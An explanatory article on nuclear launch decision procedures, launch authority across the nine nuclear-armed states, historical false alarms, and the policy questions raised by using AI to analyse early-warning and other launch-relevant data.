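# Nuclear launch decisions and the rules for using AI to analyse launch-relevant data

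## How an order to use nuclear weapons is given

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has a procedure for deciding whether to use them and for sending that decision to the people who would fire them. The procedure involves sensors to detect an attack, officers who assess the sensor data, a leader or small group with the power to decide, and crews who act only on an order they can verify. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s. Governments are now replacing much of the old equipment, and some armed forces want to use newer kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) for the same work. Whether an AI system should handle a given piece of data depends largely on how the data is used in the next step of the procedure.

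This section uses the United States as its example because that country has published the most about its own arrangements. Its rules for alert levels and for certifying equipment are still secret, though, and public accounts draw on handbooks, testimony and the work of former officials.

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which leaders receive warning, decide on nuclear use and send orders. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Department of Defense assigns to it: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them. NC3 grew piece by piece over decades, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems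 on the ground, in the air and in space. Together they must ensure that crews can always carry out a presidential order and that no weapon ever goes off without one, two demands that are in tension.

Launch-relevant data covers the sensor readings, assessments, plans, force-status reports and messages that could change whether, when or how a state uses nuclear weapons. It includes more than warning of an attack. Examples are a satellite's infrared reading, a report that a bomber wing is ready to fly, and an analyst's view of why Russian missile launchers have left their garrisons.

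### Detection and assessment

A ballistic missile burns hot for the first few minutes of flight. American satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System scan for that heat and, according to Cortino and Murphy, detect a launch within minutes of liftoff. As the missile coasts through the middle of its flight, large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom can track it. The heat signatures and radar returns yield a set of tracks, from which software calculates where each missile is heading and how long it has left to fly.

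The tracks feed a network called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, which collates data from space and ground sensors, including those that detect nuclear explosions. The network is used to establish whether North America, or American assets or allies, are under attack. Much of the early sorting is automated. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes preset thresholds, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, that trigger an alert automatically. The alert goes to command centres, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers compare it with other sources before passing an assessment upwards.

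The main rule at this stage is dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack warning with two sensor types that rely on different physical signals, such as infrared and radar. A fault or unusual light that causes a false alarm on an infrared satellite is unlikely to cause one on a radar at the same moment. Public accounts differ on how strict the rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, while Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, suggests that the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the President. Both could be right if Saltini and colleagues are describing a formal finding of attack and Hays an early telephone call, but the open literature does not settle the question.

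The rule also bears on the use of AI. If one model merged the satellite and radar data before any officer saw them, the two sources would no longer be judged independently, even though the sensors themselves would still be independent, because a single error in the model could distort the interpretation of both.

### The conference and the options

If the assessment looks serious, the command centre connects the President with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's senior military officer) and the commander of US Strategic Command, or STRATCOM, which runs the nuclear forces from Omaha, Nebraska. Hays describes a series of such conferences. In the first, participants weigh the early warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference follows. In the last, participants oversee the sending of orders. Each conference follows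 a script so that participants don't have to improvise the agenda while missiles are in flight.

At this point the President receives a briefing that assesses the attack and explains the possible replies. It contains very little raw data. Decision support is software that filters, summarises, ranks or recommends, but leaves the formal decision to a person. According to Saltini and colleagues, command centres already use such software to set out options and their consequences under time pressure. The officers who speak to the President are partly reading from its output.

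Planners write most of the options long before any order is given. A military aide who stays close to the President carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans and the means of communication. The President can pick from those plans or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM for something else. STRATCOM can also tailor a strike to a crisis that the standing plans did not foresee, which it calls adaptive planning. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, doubted how free the President's choice is in practice. He argued in *Loose Cannons* (2020) that the whole posture channels a President towards the pre-programmed plans, and that in a confrontation the President "might become the steamrolled party". His argument rests on how the organisation works, since no President has ever had to make this choice for real. Even so,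 the people who draft the options, and any software that ranks them, can influence the decision without having any authority over it.

### The decision, the code and the crews

Sole authority is the power of one leader to order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. The US President has this power, which the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King’s Weapons* traces to NSC-30, a National Security Council paper of 1948. The President may consult advisers and allies, but neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the order. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that officers who doubted the order's legality would probably raise the matter and seek changes before they considered refusing.

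To give the order, the President reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit" to officers at the Pentagon. The code proves only who is speaking. The Pentagon and STRATCOM then turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order to the forces. Pre-programmed systems can compose this message rapidly once a human has decided. It goes out over several routes at once, including satellite links, ultra-high-frequency radio and very-low-frequency signals, which an aircraft sends through a long trailing antenna and which can reach submarines under water.

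Crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers receive the message and check it against codes that their commanders distributed in advance in sealed authenticators. Two authorised people must perform each critical task together. Most American weapons also have an electronic lock, called a permissive action link, that opens only with a further code. Bombers can turn back after takeoff, but a land-based missile cannot be stopped once it has left the silo.

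The message sent to launch crews contains the order but none of the evidence behind it. Crews can therefore verify that the order is authentic, but they cannot check whether the reported attack is real. Any check on the warning has to happen before the order is sent, in the stages that involve the most data and where most proposals would use AI.

### How much time is left for the decision

Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, called the system "designed for speed and decisiveness". Speed is needed because a long-range missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one fired from the sea closer to American shores would take about half as long. If the United States wanted to fire before the attack damaged its weapons or its command system, it would have to complete every step from detection to launch in that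 time. The Service also reports that some analysts estimate the President would have less than 10 of the 30 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose.

The figures below are calculated by subtraction from those two flight times and that one estimate. They illustrate the time pressure and do not come from any official timetable.

| | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a submarine closer in |
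|---|---|---|
| Flight time | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Every step except the President's deliberation | more than 20 minutes | more than 20 minutes, if no step goes faster |
| Left for the President | less than 10 minutes | nothing; the budget is at least 5 minutes short |
| Left if the other steps took only 10 minutes | about 20 minutes | about 5 minutes |

The 20 minutes have to cover the delay before a satellite registers the launch, the wait for a second sensor, the officers' assessment, locating the President, opening the conference, authentication, transmission and the launch itself. Public sources are vague about how the time is divided among these steps. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, has published a timeline to show how much of the half hour is spent determining that an attack is under way, and the group says the order can go out in minutes.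 Some steps overlap, because the first conference can open while the radars are still tracking. But the missile's flight time fixes the total, so any extra time spent confirming the attack leaves less for the President.

A submarine-launched attack leaves too little time to complete every step at the normal pace and respond before the missiles land. Staff could hurry the steps other than the President's decision, the President could decide on weaker evidence, or the United States could accept the loss of some silos and command posts and retaliate later. However, an article in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* concedes that, on paper, the protocol leaves enough time for all the steps. It is hard to know how far this would hold in practice, because a drill cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack or a President who is asleep.

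Hays reasons that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, leaving time for a longer conference among more people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop of 30 specialists, also records the opposite worry that faster analysis may encourage faster decisions and leave no extra time to deliberate. The participants also noted that governments can create decision time by means other than AI. Software can shorten the processing of a radar return, but it cannot make the missile come into the radar's view any sooner. On a short flight, that wait may take up a large part of the time available.

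### Decisions made under attack and decisions made over days

The President would face the time limit described above only if warning of a large attack arrived and the United States wanted to fire before the warheads landed. Hays distinguishes three policies. Launch on tactical warning means retaliating once the attack is confirmed but before anything has exploded. Launch under attack means waiting for the first detonations before retaliating. Riding out an attack means absorbing it and retaliating afterwards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative instead uses "launch under attack" for firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air, which is Hays's first policy. The United States deliberately leaves open which of the three policies it would follow.

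A US President could wait before ordering a launch, because submarines at sea might survive an attack and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. Critics of the option to launch promptly say that removing it would make a President wait for better information, and that past false warnings show why waiting is valuable. Defenders answer that nobody is obliged to use the option, and that a President would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, adds that an evident ability to respond promptly complicates an adversary's planning and so makes an attack less likely. The disagreement is about how a leader would behave with ten minutes to decide and a frightening briefing, and there is no direct evidence on that.

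Other decisions would come slowly. A war in Europe might escalate over weeks, or a President might consider using nuclear weapons first, which American policy has never ruled out. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a launch on warning may leave minutes, while in other cases leaders may have days or weeks. In these slower decisions, the President would hear intelligence on the adversary's intentions, reports on the state of both sides' forces, and plans that rest on choices made long before, rather than missile tracks. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, STRATCOM and the regional commands nominate, vet and select targets through a deliberate process. An error in that work could remain in a war plan for a long time before anyone consulted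 the plan.

For these slower decisions, speed is mostly no longer a reason to use AI, so an AI tool has to be justified by its accuracy. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought AI outputs less worrying where people have time to validate them. But Shanahan warns that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems, outside NC3, may shape what leaders believe without their knowing that AI was involved. People cannot validate an AI contribution they don't know about, so the extra time helps only if such contributions are labelled.

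### The three loops, and what counts as AI

Officials usually describe the human role with the metaphor of a loop. A human is in the loop when the system cannot take a given action until a person authorises it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself but a person can intervene to stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene.

The terms make sense only when applied to a particular action, and the launch sequence contains many. As the process is publicly described, the President is in the loop for the decision to fire, and two crew members are in the loop for the launch. The automatic alert goes out without anyone authorising it, but officers then examine it and can judge it false, so they are closer to being on the loop. The statement "there is a human in the loop" can therefore be true of the launch without describing how the warning was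 made. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon went beyond the launch itself and promised to keep a person in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end nuclear use, according to the Congressional Research Service. The scope of that promise depends heavily on the word "informing", and the wording leaves unclear whether sorting radar tracks or summarising an intelligence file counts as critical.

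People use "AI" to mean at least three sorts of software. The oldest follows rules that engineers wrote down, such as a threshold for heat or speed. Its designers can trace why it raised an alert, though they may not have foreseen every case. A machine-learning classifier learns its rules from examples. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Northrop Grumman was developing one for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It was meant to use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Such a tool can only be as good as its examples, and there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text. They can summarise a thousand reports or draft a list of options, but they can also write fluent sentences that are wrong.

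Sources that seem to contradict each other about whether AI is already used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are often describing different software. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had reported that the United States already used AI there, meaning rule-based systems, to fuse data for tactical early warning. It thought the government was probably exploring machine learning as well, and said it was unclear whether generative models were under consideration. Saltini and colleagues judged it highly likely that states had begun to integrate cutting-edge AI, but they inferred this from STRATCOM's statements and from partnerships between AI companies and the nuclear weapons laboratories. Those partnerships don't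 show that a language model is used in the warning chain.

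## Who may give the order in each nuclear-armed state

Nuclear-armed states publish more about who may order a nuclear strike than about any other step in the procedure. According to what they have published, one person holds this authority in the United States, Russia, Britain, France and North Korea. A committee holds it in China, India and Pakistan, though the chairman may dominate the committee. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons and has published nothing about who controls them.

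Scholars have seldom compared launch authority across the nine nuclear-armed states. Before Lewis and Tertrais's *The Finger on the Button* (2019), almost nothing devoted to the subject had appeared since a 1975 report to the US House of Representatives. In the table, "official" means that a law, decree or government statement supports the entry. "Reconstruction" means that scholars and journalists have pieced it together from interviews, memoirs and leaks.

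| State | Who decides | Who advises or must agree | Who transmits and executes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Defense Secretary, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and STRATCOM commander advise; nobody must agree | Pentagon command centre and STRATCOM; missile, submarine and bomber crews | Official |
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff; accounts differ on whether either must agree | General Staff; missile, submarine and bomber crews | Official on the President, otherwise reconstruction |
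| China | Central Military Commission, under its chairman | Senior Communist Party leaders, probably | The commission's staff; mainly the Rocket Force | Official on the commission, otherwise reconstruction |
| United Kingdom | Prime Minister | Ministers and the Chief of the Defence Staff advise | Naval headquarters at Northwood; submarine crew | Official on the Prime Minister, otherwise mostly reconstruction |
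| France | President | No published rule requires anyone's agreement | Chief of the defence staff; submarine crews and aircrews | Official |
| India | Political Council, which the Prime Minister chairs | Executive Council, which the National Security Adviser chairs | Strategic Forces Command | Official |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, which the Prime Minister chairs | Ministers and military chiefs who sit on it | Strategic Plans Division and the strategic forces | Official on membership; reconstruction on who would prevail |
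| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, as President of State Affairs | A command body that he appoints | The same body; missile units | Official on paper; practice unknown |
| Israel | Prime Minister, probably with the defence minister | Unknown | Unknown | Reconstruction |

### States where one leader decides

*Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, a scholarly paper on US launch authority, places the American system at the centralised end of a range that runs to collective decision-making. The President's sole authority began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall wrote on a memo that nobody was to release the next bomb over Japan without the President's express authority. President Truman later told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use the bomb. The weapons had no locks then,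 so anyone who held one could set it off. The Federation of American Scientists recounts these episodes in its history of launch authority and notes that officials now defend the rule mainly by arguing that it allows a fast response.

Allies have never had a lasting say in the American decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain could use atomic weapons against a third party only with each other's consent, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that arrangement. Later understandings, including NATO guidelines of 1962, provide for consultation only if time and circumstances allow.

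Russia's published nuclear deterrence policy, which President Putin reissued in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the President. The President, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each reportedly have a nuclear briefcase, called the Cheget. According to some accounts, the General Staff can act on the order only if a second briefcase holder also sends a code. According to others, the extra briefcases are for consultation and backup. If a second code is required, Russia has a concurrence rule that the United States lacks, but no official text confirms the requirement.

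The British government states that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, even as part of a NATO response. The order would pass through the naval headquarters at Northwood to the one submarine always on patrol. France has put more of its chain of command into law. Its constitution gives the President command of the armed forces, and its defence code makes the chief of the defence staff responsible for having the President's order carried out. Neither state has published a rule that lets a minister or general veto the decision.

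A law North Korea passed in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un, as President of State Affairs, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. The law also provides for a command body, whose members he appoints, to help him make and carry out decisions about their use. Outsiders cannot check whether that body works as described.

Most of what outsiders believe about launch authority in Israel comes from the historian Avner Cohen and the recollections of retired officials. Their accounts suggest that neither the prime minister nor the defence minister could order a launch alone. That would make Israel's rules more restrictive than those of the United States, but the evidence is weak.

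### States where a committee decides

China's 2006 defence white paper put the nuclear force under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces for the Communist Party. The constitution gives the commission's chairman, Xi Jinping, overall responsibility for its work, so a launch order may not need a vote of the commission. Scholars generally expect the party's top leaders to take part in the decision. Since 2023 Xi has removed several of the generals on the commission, which makes it harder to say who could disagree with him. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the term NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) has a narrower meaning in China, where it refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems, so American and Chinese officials could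 use it to mean different things.

India announced its arrangement in a short statement in January 2003. Only the Political Council, chaired by the Prime Minister, can authorise nuclear use. The Executive Council, chaired by the National Security Adviser, provides information for the decision and carries out the Political Council's directives. The statement does not specify whether the Political Council must agree unanimously or whether the Prime Minister could act against its advice.

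Pakistan's National Security Council created the National Command Authority in February 2000. A 2007 ordinance gave the authority complete command and control over the use of nuclear technology, according to Dawn's *President to head Command Authority* (2007). The country's president chaired it at first, and the prime minister does now. The Strategic Plans Division, a military-run staff, administers and carries out the authority's policy, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *National Command Authority (NCA)*. Pakistan has changed its command structure since late 2025.

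Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment of November 2025 created a Chief of Defence Forces, a post that the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, holds alongside his existing one. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) concludes that he will exercise full command over the Strategic Plans Division. The amendment also created a Commander of the National Strategic Command. The European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA, says this officer oversees the nuclear command and reports through the army. Under a change to the army law in The Gazette of Pakistan (2025), the prime minister reappoints the commander on the recommendation of the Chief of Defence Forces, and courts may not review the choice.

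Parliament then amended the nuclear law, with both houses passing the National Command Authority (Amendment) Bill on 20 August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026). The text from the National Assembly of Pakistan (2026) removes one entry from the list of members and adds the Commander of the National Strategic Command. Abbasi, in *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command structure*, reports that the Chief of Defence Forces also replaces the chairman of the old Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee throughout the law, effective from 27 November 2025. A companion act makes the Chief of Defence Forces the prime minister's principal military adviser, according to APP's *NA passes National Command Authority, Defence Forces of Pakistan bills* (2026).

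The prime minister still chairs the authority, so the formal power to decide has not moved. But the same officer now advises the prime minister, commands the armed forces and, if Chatham House is right, controls the staff that prepares and executes the decision. Parliament can remove that officer only by a two-thirds majority, according to the EUAA. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research group, had already judged that the military would probably prevail over civilians in a war or crisis. The new structure makes that outcome more likely, although it has not been tested in either.

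### When the leader is dead or out of reach

A state can prepare for the loss of its leader in two main ways. Succession passes the office and all its powers to another person. Predelegation authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, without transferring the office.

In the United States, the vice president is first in the line of succession, followed by the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then members of the cabinet. No general inherits the power to order a launch, but the job of transmitting the order can pass from one military unit to another. If an attack destroyed the Pentagon's command centre, a command post aboard an E-4B aircraft could take over. Another aircraft, the E-6B, backs up STRATCOM's operations centre and can launch land-based missiles if their own control centres are out of action. The crews of these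 aircraft would still need an order from the president or a lawful successor.

American presidents once delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in advance. In 1956 President Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use them against bombers attacking US territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the President or had no time to try. He wanted this because warning and communications were poor, but he also worried about giving commanders too much latitude. Standing orders codenamed Furtherance called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack, regardless of which country had attacked. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise these orders, and he did.

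The Federation of American Scientists concludes that later presidents withdrew the remaining predelegated authority, apparently ending with a limited air defence power in 1992. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told the Federation that officials gradually came to think the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications also made the authority easier to give up. Many details are still secret, so the claim that no predelegation remains rests more on historians and former officials than on published orders.

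Former officials are less certain about what would happen after the first nuclear strike. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, said the President or a successor should make the original decision. He also pictured a future in which a President approves one broad option and autonomous weapons then choose when and how to strike without further approval. Chris McGuire, formerly of the State Department, assumed that others, perhaps including AI, would make many of the later decisions. Both were speculating, and Vaddi noted that no US nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now.

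Britain relies partly on letters that each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board. A commander would open the "letter of last resort" only after concluding that an attack had destroyed the British government. The instruction could reportedly be to retaliate, hold fire, join an allied navy or use the commander's own judgement. Prime ministers also name deputies who could make the decision if the prime minister were killed or out of contact. Much of what the public knows about this comes from the historian Peter Hennessy, who interviewed former ministers and submariners.

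The letters are unusual because the Prime Minister chooses a response years before any attack, and the submarine commander must later establish whether the conditions for it exist. One reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. In that situation, a radio signal would be launch-relevant data, although nobody would normally class it as nuclear.

If the president can no longer serve, the French constitution makes the president of the Senate acting head of state, and the Russian constitution passes the role to the prime minister. India's 2003 statement mentions approved alternate chains of command for retaliation but does not name the people in them. China, Pakistan and Israel have not published a specific line of nuclear succession. Russia's Perimeter system and a clause in North Korea's 2022 law provide for at least partly automatic retaliation if the leadership is lost.

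### The debate over sole authority

American critics object that the president alone can order a launch even when there is plenty of time to involve others. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that the need for an immediate decision is the exception, and that several people could share the decision in most scenarios. In polling by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with this sole authority.

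Defenders reply that a President could not start a nuclear war on a whim. Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, told the Federation of American Scientists that an order given when there was no evident crisis would prompt questions, and that officers must refuse an illegal one. Kehler said that before going further, he would ask why anyone was discussing nuclear weapons. But Weaver conceded that there is little protection against a President who behaves erratically during a war, when a strike is easier to justify.

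Protection against an unlawful launch order also depends on a few senior officers at the command centre and at STRATCOM, because launch crews see none of the evidence and presume that an authenticated order is lawful. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to check with him or the Secretary of State before acting on a launch order from President Nixon. In the last days of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him about any launch order. Neither man had the legal power to block one. Their actions show that senior officials doubted the formal safeguards, but nobody knows whether the informal ones would have worked.

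Some proposed reforms would bar the President from using nuclear weapons first without congressional approval. One is the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu. They argue that a first nuclear strike is plainly an act of war, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Opponents point out that the United States might already be at war, and that the President's powers as commander in chief are broadest in wartime. It could also be unclear whether striking missiles being readied for launch counts as first use. Whether Congress can impose such a limit is unresolved, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President’s Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*.

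Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, considers restraints on first use a promising area for reform, but notes that few members of Congress have backed the existing bills and that allies who rely on American protection want the United States to keep the option of nuclear use against an adversary that inflicts extreme damage. H.R. 8902, a milder bill listed by the Congressional Research Service, would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when Congress has not declared war, but would not give Congress the power to stop the order.

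Another group of reforms would require a second official to agree to a launch. National security specialists Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that the Secretary of Defense certify that an order is valid and the Attorney General certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. Representative Scott Peters has introduced a bill under which the Secretary of Defense would certify any first-strike order to Congress. With a formal check in place, officers would no longer have to improvise one by disobeying. Critics answer that an unelected official would gain a veto over an elected President, that someone the President appointed might not resist anyway, and that the second official might be dead or unreachable in a crisis.

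The last objection is strongest against a rule covering every launch, including retaliation under attack. It is weaker against the Betts and Waxman proposal, because a President considering first use would usually have time to find a second official or a deputy. The objection about independence is harder to answer, because two officials who read the same briefing would be judging the same evidence, so a concurrence rule would do little about an error in the underlying analysis.

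Experts have not agreed on which problem they most want to solve. Wellerstein (2020), a historian of nuclear weapons, found little systematic comparison of the proposals. The Federation of American Scientists compared several in 2025, found serious drawbacks in each, and concluded that sole authority might be the best option for as long as nuclear weapons exist. That conclusion relies heavily on constitutional objections that no court has tested.

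### Deciding, advising and tasking an analyst

Several states distinguish the authority to order a launch from the duty to advise on it. General John Hyten told a congressional hearing that as STRATCOM commander he would give advice, while the President had the authority to order a launch. In a 2021 memorandum to Congress, Milley placed himself in the "chain of communication" but outside the chain of command. He would help authenticate the order and make sure the President was fully informed. India's Executive Council and Pakistan's Chief of Defence Forces also have formal advisory roles.

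A further question is who may ask a person or a piece of software to analyse launch-relevant data and produce an answer that could reach the leader. Public American documents deal with this mostly at the level of organisations. The President issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve, and the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions. Military planners then match weapons to targets, while lawyers review the options. Planners and lawyers at STRATCOM, the Joint Staff and the Secretary's office would also review any option drawn up during a crisis, but more quickly.

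These arrangements assign the work to institutions but do not specify which officers may give which data to an AI system, or who must be told when they do. Classified directives may specify this. Su and colleagues find that states broadly agree that nuclear decisions need human control but have yet to define which specific actions must remain under human oversight.

An analyst with no authority over launch can still affect whether an order goes ahead. Weaver argued that a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans could be proportionate under the law of armed conflict, if planners could show a lawyer that it would have that effect. To show this, they would need estimates of what the strike would destroy and what the enemy would do without it. If an AI model produced those estimates, its errors could make an unlawful strike look lawful to the officers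 responsible for questioning it.

The President's sole authority to order a launch does not by itself allow every subordinate to use any tool on the President's behalf. An adviser's duty to keep the President informed also does not permit the adviser to enter satellite data or war plans into a language model. An officer on a warning shift can learn from public documents who may order a launch and who would brief the President, but not whether the rules allow using an AI model to check the latest radar tracks.

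## Duty rosters, two-person rules and past false alarms

Laws and directives give powers to posts, from the President down to the senior watch officer at the Pentagon's command centre. For the junior posts, a commander's duty roster determines who holds those powers at a given hour. The officer rostered for a warning shift may watch the warning displays, ask a radar site to check a reading and phone a warning up the chain of command, which an off-duty colleague of the same rank normally may not do.

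### Who is on shift

Two US Air Force officers staff each underground missile launch control centre, traditionally for a 24-hour alert, and are responsible for ten missiles. The arriving pair checks the codes and the state of the missiles before the departing pair leaves. A ballistic-missile submarine carries a crew of about 150, and two full crews take turns on patrols of around eleven weeks. A one-star general or admiral leads each watch team at the Pentagon's command centre.

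*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the best public description of what people on shift may do on their own. The two senators were investigating false alarms at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado that assesses attack warnings. At the time, Strategic Air Command (SAC), a forerunner of STRATCOM, ran the US bombers and land-based missiles.

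| On duty in 1980 | Could do without asking | Could not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| SAC duty controller | Send alert crews to their bombers and have them start engines | Send the bombers on an attack |
| Duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre | Open a conference to assess a warning | Settle whether North America was under attack |
| NORAD commander | Judge whether the data showed a threat | Order retaliation |
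| Military assistant to the national security adviser | Join the conference call and wake the adviser | Decide on a reply |

In 1979, command posts held 1,544 routine conferences of this kind, which dealt with harmless events or changes to the sensors, and 78 to assess possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Four times in those 18 months, they moved up to the next level, which includes the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. By the end of that period, they had never convened the last level, which includes the President.

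The link at the White House was one person, Colonel William Odom. The Pentagon called him at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 about a reported missile launch from a submarine off Oregon, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A radar had actually detected a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom said afterwards that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The following March, a Soviet test missile set off another alert because some of its possible impact points were in Alaska, Canada and Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reported that he joined the conference call within a minute and that it ended after five. A stand-in without the right telephone or clearance could not have helped in so little time.

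Rosters also fail in more ordinary ways. An officer near the end of a 24-hour alert is tired. A qualified substitute may not recognise a display's quirks as the regular officer would. A departing team may forget to mention that engineers are testing the software. A duty officer who cannot reach a superior must either wait or use someone else's authority. Fixing one problem can also cause another. In 2014 the Air Force suspended nearly half the launch officers at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, over cheating in proficiency tests, and the remaining crews had to stand extra alerts.

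### Two people, both of them screened

Launch crews work in pairs under the two-person rule. The Pentagon's definition requires each person to be able to recognise when the other takes a wrong or unauthorised step, so an untrained companion does not satisfy the rule. In a missile launch control centre, the launch switches are too far apart for one person to turn them all, and a second centre normally has to send a matching command.

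The two-person rule protects well against one person acting alone but, like a requirement for a second official's consent, much less against an error in the evidence that both people see. It applies to handling and launching weapons, but the public rules do not clearly extend it to interpreting a warning.

Anyone who fills such a post must first pass the Personnel Reliability Program, governed by the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5210.42* (2015). According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), staff must be dependable, mentally alert, technically proficient and emotionally stable, with sound judgement and a positive attitude to nuclear duty. A certifying official weighs each person's conduct as a whole. The parent instruction, reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, covers soldiers, civilians and contractors.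 It requires US citizenship, a security clearance with a new investigation every five years, and full qualification for the post. The Department of Energy, which builds the weapons, continuously evaluates people with access to nuclear explosive devices under its own *Human Reliability Program* (2004).

Officials can take someone off nuclear duty at short notice, for example because of a new prescription or a family crisis. A roster that is only a few days old can therefore list an officer who is no longer eligible.

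### Thule, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, generated a report of a Soviet missile attack. It had picked up echoes from the moon, and staff quickly realised the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, far longer than an echo from a missile. The computer could match the late echo to a more recent pulse and so calculate that the object was much closer than it was.

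NORAD's commander was away that day, so the decision fell to his Canadian deputy, Air Marshal Roy Slemon. He reportedly asked where Khrushchev was and learned that the Soviet leader was in New York for a United Nations meeting. The length of the episode is not well established. Nathan Orlando's article in the journal *Survival*, as RTVI summarises it, describes the radar station correcting the report before NORAD informed the President. It also repeats the popular claim that the warning had a 99.9 percent probability. Nobody could have measured such a probability, because the radar was new and there had been no real attack to calibrate it against. The figure probably began as a label for the system's highest alarm level.

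### The simulated attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The false data ran for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD assessed that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. In the meantime, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without the President. Staff at the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which were tracking no missiles. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning was very probably false almost from the start.

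Engineers were using a simulated attack to test software on NORAD's computers, and the simulation crossed into the live displays. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the popular account, in which a technician loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this account a distortion. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

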